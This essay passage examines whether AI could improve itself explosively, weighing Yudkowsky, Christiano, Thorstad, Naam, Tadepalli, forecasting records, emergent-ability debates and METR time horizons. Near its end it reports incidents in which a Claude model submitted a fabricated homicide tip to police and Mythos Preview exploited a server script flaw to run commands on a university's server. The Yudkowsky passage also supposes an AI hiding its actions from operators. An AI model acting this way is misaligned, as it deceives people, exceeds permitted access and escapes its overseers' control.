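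Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI can rewrite the software that organises its work in seconds, but developing a better training process takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The quickest improvements affect only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out soon if nothing else changed. He therefore thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate as machines replaced human researchers, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off.

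An intelligence explosion could level off well below the highest intelligence possible, because it reached one of the lower ceilings that Ord lists or because the system became too complicated to improve. We therefore could not tell from seeing one begin how much room there is above human intelligence.

We might not recognise the beginning either. Suppose ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, ability would be finite on every date, even though the growth looks as if it would reach infinity. Whether ability ever becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the process, which a few months of measurements can't reveal. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their rounds of improvement take, since that would be better evidence of what could happen next.

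### Yudkowsky and Christiano

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to introduce the problem. The reactor's behaviour depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to, on average. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team raised it to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. It grew slowly because it relied on a small share of neutrons that atoms release late. If the number had been 1.0006 without these late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the same return per round can produce growth about 1,200 times as fast if the rounds are shorter, which is Ord's point about time.

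Yudkowsky asks what the corresponding number is for intelligence, or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He describes three outcomes:

- **Fizzle.** Each advance is so much harder than the last that progress dies away.
- **Combustion.** The return is slightly above one, and AI speeds up growth gradually, much as past technologies have.
- **Explosion.** The return is well above one and the rounds are short, so an AI far surpasses people before anyone can do much about it.

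Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion because he sees "great visible headroom" above human level and knows of no reason why improvement should become much harder just after a machine reaches it. He also expects an AI to choose the quickest returns, which means rewriting its own code before building chip factories. Quick returns compound, so an investment that grows by a factor of 1.001 every hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that grows 100-fold in the same time. Yudkowsky accepts that changes to code will eventually reach a limit, but he thinks an AI could by then be capable enough to invent much better hardware.

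Only the first of these reasons is about room, and it can't support the conclusion alone. With the same amount of room, progress could fizzle out instead of exploding if each step up took ten times the resources of the one before.

Christiano also expects machines to go far beyond us, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about how they will get there. In a 2018 essay he argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. If investors could fund a system capable of taking over the world, they could have funded one capable of transforming it six months earlier for half the price, and few would pass up the profits. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

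Even the slower of these doublings, over four years, would take growth of 19% a year, whereas the world economy now grows by about 3%. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), Scott Alexander compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Christiano wasn't certain of his prediction, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

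When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky attacked the assumption that a slightly worse design gives slightly worse results. A reactor in which each neutron leads to 0.999 others differs very little from one in which it leads to 1.001. But after 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has almost died out and the second is about 22,000 times as strong as it was at the start. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to wait, while one that can hide everything may act at once. Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, but thought the gap might be only a month or an hour.

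The reactor example shows that small changes in design can sometimes have large effects, but it can't show that AI research has a similarly sharp threshold. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their own research, and so far this mediocre stage has lasted much longer than a month. This favours Christiano, though less than it might seem, because a reactor can also stay just below the threshold until someone moves the control rods.

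### Doubts about the feedback loop

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad, a philosopher, grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach roughly human intelligence. He says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, then gives four reasons to doubt that growth would stay fast for long enough to produce such machines.

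First, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Chips improved steadily between 1971 and 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on research, while progress per researcher fell 18-fold. AI could supply many more researchers, so this objection is decisive only if the difficulty grows faster than the number of researchers.

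Thorstad's second reason is that one slow step can hold up everything else. If AI makes nine tenths of the work instantaneous but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process gets only ten times faster. That rules out growth to infinity, but in the example with the highest limit, the same tenfold speedup took ability from 1 to about 1,020 in a year. So even if Thorstad is right that machines won't improve explosively for long, we could still see a very large jump.

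In the same passage, Thorstad briefly questions how much room there is. He suggests that, after decades of research, the best search methods and neural networks may already be close to the best possible. The fast Fourier transform did turn out to be close to optimal. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms still make each unit of AI computing three times as effective every year, so the field doesn't seem to be running out of improvements.

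The third reason is that energy, money and the size of atoms limit how far chips can improve. The last is that several decades of exponential growth in computing power brought only roughly linear improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein shapes. This argument depends heavily on how performance is measured, since a steady rise in chess rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad reasonably replies that anyone who believes in explosive growth should name a measure that shows it.

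A curve can fit past growth well without showing when that growth will slow. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of the human population, and it predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. Growth has since slowed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

### Measuring the loop

Recent critics have tried to estimate whether each improvement in AI leads to enough further improvement to keep the feedback loop going. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. In a simple model, each unit of progress makes another 0.1 to 0.2 units possible, those units make more progress possible in the same proportion, and so on. All the further progress adds only 11 to 25% to the original.

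Naam, a futurist and novelist, objects only to the idea of a sudden runaway and doesn't argue that people are near a limit on intelligence. He thinks AI is already superintelligent in some narrow fields and expects it to progress very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. He published in September, two months before OpenAI's perplexity figures showed their recent acceleration, and he warned that forecasters have often underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published the essay, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way.

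Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a much less settled conclusion. Earlier models assumed that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible, because no number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress:

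- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only this improves, a company has to spread the same computers over more and more tasks.
- **Efficiency** is how much research AI gets done with each unit of computing. If only this improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else up.

An explosion driven by software alone requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates a return for each, which has to be greater than one for progress to keep accelerating without more computers or human researchers. His estimate is 3.45 for capability (plausible range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations he ran across these uncertainties. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency, but occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

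At Tadepalli's central estimate, a return of 1.07, the acceleration would be gentle. Once the model settles into its long-run pattern, accumulated research has to increase about 20,000-fold before the growth rate doubles, whereas with a return of 2 it would only have to double. Acceleration this slow becomes a jump only if there is an enormous amount of room. Tadepalli's model has no upper limit, so it can't be used to determine whether that room exists. It also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computers for training and experiments would slow progress down.

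Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated the room for improvement in AI software in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They estimated that once AI can do all AI research, software could still improve by roughly 6 to 16 factors of ten, meaning that the best possible software would do the same work with between a millionth and a ten-million-billionth of the computing. They thought there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

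These limits are mostly educated guesses. The estimate came partly from asking people how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency and having others review the answers. It includes a 3- to 30-fold allowance for improvements nobody had specifically identified, which one author called "especially ungrounded" in the discussion of the paper.

Uncertainty about how much room there is may matter less here than it seems. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, even the lowest estimate, a millionfold improvement, amounts to more than 12 years of ordinary progress, and the highest to more than 33. If Forethought's range is roughly right, there is enough room for ten years of progress to happen in one, and whether it does depends on the speed of the loop. But the range describes how much more efficient software could become, which doesn't necessarily mean there is as much room for better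 minds.

### Jumps in capability and jumps in effects

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly because they measure different things. Christiano's prediction is about AI's effect on world output, while Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with what AI can do. He said in the debate that he expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. If world output never doubled in four years, that would count against Christiano's prediction, but it wouldn't show that AI itself had improved in a jump.

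A large jump in capability can have very little practical effect. Yudkowsky's example is vaccine design, which already takes as little as a day. An AI that could do it in an hour would hardly get vaccines to patients any sooner, because most of the delay comes from testing, approval and manufacture. Yudkowsky thinks many earlier, weaker systems will have little economic effect for the same reason, even if they could in principle do a great deal.

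Steady progress can also have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and failing any one of them ruins the job. An AI fails at 5% of steps at first and halves that rate every year.

| Year | Failure rate per step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.31% | 73% |

Someone tracking an AI's failure rate would see the same improvement every year, while an employer tracking finished jobs would see the AI go from almost useless to succeeding more than half the time in three years. The choice of measure may sometimes explain why abilities seem to emerge abruptly in larger models.

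AlphaFold jumped in capability and also crossed a practical threshold. For about a decade, the best programs in the main contest for predicting protein shapes had scored around 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. The first AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. The two gains were broadly similar, but only the second brought predictions close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaFold 2 was therefore good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, unlike the first AlphaFold.

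Prices create thresholds too, and these don't require any room above human level. Suppose an accountant charges $100 for a job, and an AI that does it equally well costs $110. Few firms would have a reason to switch. If the AI's cost fell by 20% the following year, to $88, many would have one, and the developer could run as many copies as it had computers for. The effect on accountants could be abrupt even if no AI ever became better at accounting than the best humans.

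## How often AI has surprised its makers and forecasters

A surprise from AI is not automatically evidence of room above human level, since a fall in AI's price alone could surprise accountants. Most surprises so far have been about when AI would match people, which is only indirect evidence of how far it could surpass them.

### Gold at the olympiad

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to results that AI went on to achieve by July 2025.

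| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the olympiad question, these forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The four results were not independent, because a single advance in training could raise all four scores, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' probabilities a 1-in-500 chance.

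The mistake was specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that both expected too much progress in some climate technologies, such as making hydrogen with renewable power.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had also estimated the probability of an AI winning olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano, who expects smooth progress, said 8%, and Yudkowsky, who expects jumps, said at least 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is only weak evidence for his theory over Christiano's, because 16% is only twice 8%. The gold was also not much of a jump, since Google DeepMind's systems had come within a point of it a year earlier.

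Someone could have given gold a 2% chance whether they thought people were near the limit of intelligence or near the bottom, so the result hardly helps us choose between those views. Grace and her colleagues ran a more relevant survey in 2023, asking 2,778 AI researchers about 39 tasks. For most of them, the typical researcher gave AI at least an even chance of success within ten years. One of the few exceptions was solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI did that within three years, so researchers had also misjudged when it would do something the best humans had failed to do.

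### Forecasts that expected too much

Other forecasters have been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ many radiologists. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of scans and that he got the timing wrong. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn, Google said AI wrote about half of its code.

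AI 2027, the scenario published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress on some measures than occurred. A reader noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion begun by tdo (2025), that the scenario had AI scoring 85% on a test of fixing real software by the end of August. The best models had reached about 75%.

Many recent forecasts use METR's time horizon. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. By March, she thought this forecast was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Anthropic's latest model had already reached about 12 hours, and she now guessed that the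 year-end figure would pass 100 hours.

Cotra's first forecast looks better than her second. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The comparison is imperfect because METR had switched to new, harder tasks, and Cotra had warned that the old ones could barely distinguish between the strongest models.

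AI seems to handle much shorter tasks inside AI companies than METR's data suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in the companies' own research. Extrapolating METR's data gives 26.7 hours for September, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That would make the real lengths about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam finds that AI 2027's projections were also more than 100 times too long.

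The 80% standard makes the gap look especially large. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of the failures may have been on tasks that nobody could have done, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks were impossible, perhaps because a file was missing, an AI would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Still, Naam has good reason to distrust forecasts that treat a test with clear answers as representative of ordinary work.

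### All-or-nothing scores

The longest argument about sudden jumps began in 2022, when Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a language model's overall loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, got under 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Jason Wei and colleagues then collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results.

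In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring often created the apparent jumps in ability. Suppose four successive models answer sums with five-digit answers and get 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the digits right. If a model earns a point only when all five digits are right, and its mistakes are independent, the scores are 0.2%, 3%, 17% and 59%. The digits improve steadily, but the first two models seem to fail almost completely and the later ones seem to improve suddenly. A short test exaggerates this, since the weakest model would probably get none of 100 questions right and seem to have no ability at all.

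Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or nearly so. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps in performance mostly disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition systems, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

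But partial credit isn't always the right measure, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit still fails. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* adds that for something like scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising it further would matter less.

Later work found that scoring does not explain everything. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models did no better than guessing on several tests until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. This pattern held even when the scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that such thresholds can partly be predicted. They gave small models extra training on a task and measured how much sooner the ability appeared. In some cases, they could then forecast whether a model trained with up to four times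 as much computation would have the ability without the extra training.

Because of the dispute, a sudden jump in a model's score is now weaker evidence that its abilities jumped too. The dispute has little bearing on the upper limit of intelligence, because people already had the abilities in question, such as adding numbers and answering exam questions.

### Seven months ahead of trend

A clearer jump came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted access to because of its hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into one index, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Most of these tests measure how well a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack.

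Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results from an unfinished version of Mythos. Both models had also scored close to the maximum on several older tests, so those tests could not have shown a large lead. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a bigger improvement in simulated attacks with many steps than in short puzzles. Mythos Preview completed one such attack from start to finish in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had done so in ten attempts.

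The evidence is much weaker for finding flaws in the first place. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to people searching for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

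Seven months is a real lead, but it is much smaller than the jumps people usually mean by an intelligence explosion, such as three years of progress in one year. It is also clearer that Mythos matched the best people than that it surpassed them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos to be as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw.

### A steady line that is also steep

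METR's time horizons have grown quickly but fairly regularly. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that they double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early in the year, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, as developers ran out of room to shift more of their computing into reinforcement learning. Growth had not slowed by November.

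METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more certain than its estimates of their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

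Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal gains in AI ability. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The steps may become easy again for very long tasks. Cotra suggests that many month-long software projects are collections of shorter tasks, in which case a system that could reliably do a week's work might not need much more ability to do a year's.

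A time horizon also can't measure how far a machine is above us. A system that could do everything a skilled person can do, however long the person needs, would have an infinite time horizon even if it could do nothing that people can't. Models are still worse than people at some tasks that are harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can use those checks in training.

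### Two companies, two speeds

Google DeepMind has reported steadier progress than some people expected from AI that helps to build AI. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research overall. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, though the new Gemini model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

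Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The two statements can both be true if research is getting harder and AI's help is now needed just to keep up the old pace. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI's help with speeding up releases, but the four models released in five weeks could each be a small improvement.

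Anthropic's progress seems to have accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's private data and found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR attributes most of the change to AI doing research. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also been falling faster. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how firmly it supports METR's conclusion.

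Doubling the pace seems to take far more than twice as much research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Ability depends on better algorithms and on computing power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers for experiments don't become more plentiful, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
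3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings the estimate to roughly ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times in their own work, which is consistent with METR's finding. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes that finding as strong evidence that AI will automate its own research sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

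Mowshowitz thinks this acceleration is several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. The scenario therefore underestimated the pace of research at one company. How reliably AI does ordinary tasks is a separate question, and by Naam's measure the scenario expected progress there to be far too fast.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description. It left the name and contact details blank and submitted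 the form.

The instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms in general. The people who wrote the list had not thought of everything a program could do on a random web page, which is a small example of the difficulty with rich domains. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

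Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with three other kinds of behaviour, including getting around restrictions on data and running commands on other people's servers. Some of these took real skill. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website, it found a script there that would return any file. It used the script to get the script's own code, found a flaw in it, and exploited the flaw to run commands on the server. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal effects, and describes most of them as persistence, in which the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

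A competent human hacker could have done the same, and sending the tip took no special skill. Much weaker programs have also surprised their makers. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, expecting them to walk or crawl, but some got their speed by growing tall and falling over.

An unexpected method can sometimes be a sign of superior ability. In the second game of their 2016 match, AlphaGo answered Lee Sedol with a move that several commentators took for a mistake but that helped it win. DeepMind found that the program had put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely for a human, and he won. Because both sides made surprising moves, the surprises alone could not show who was better, but AlphaGo's four wins in five games could.
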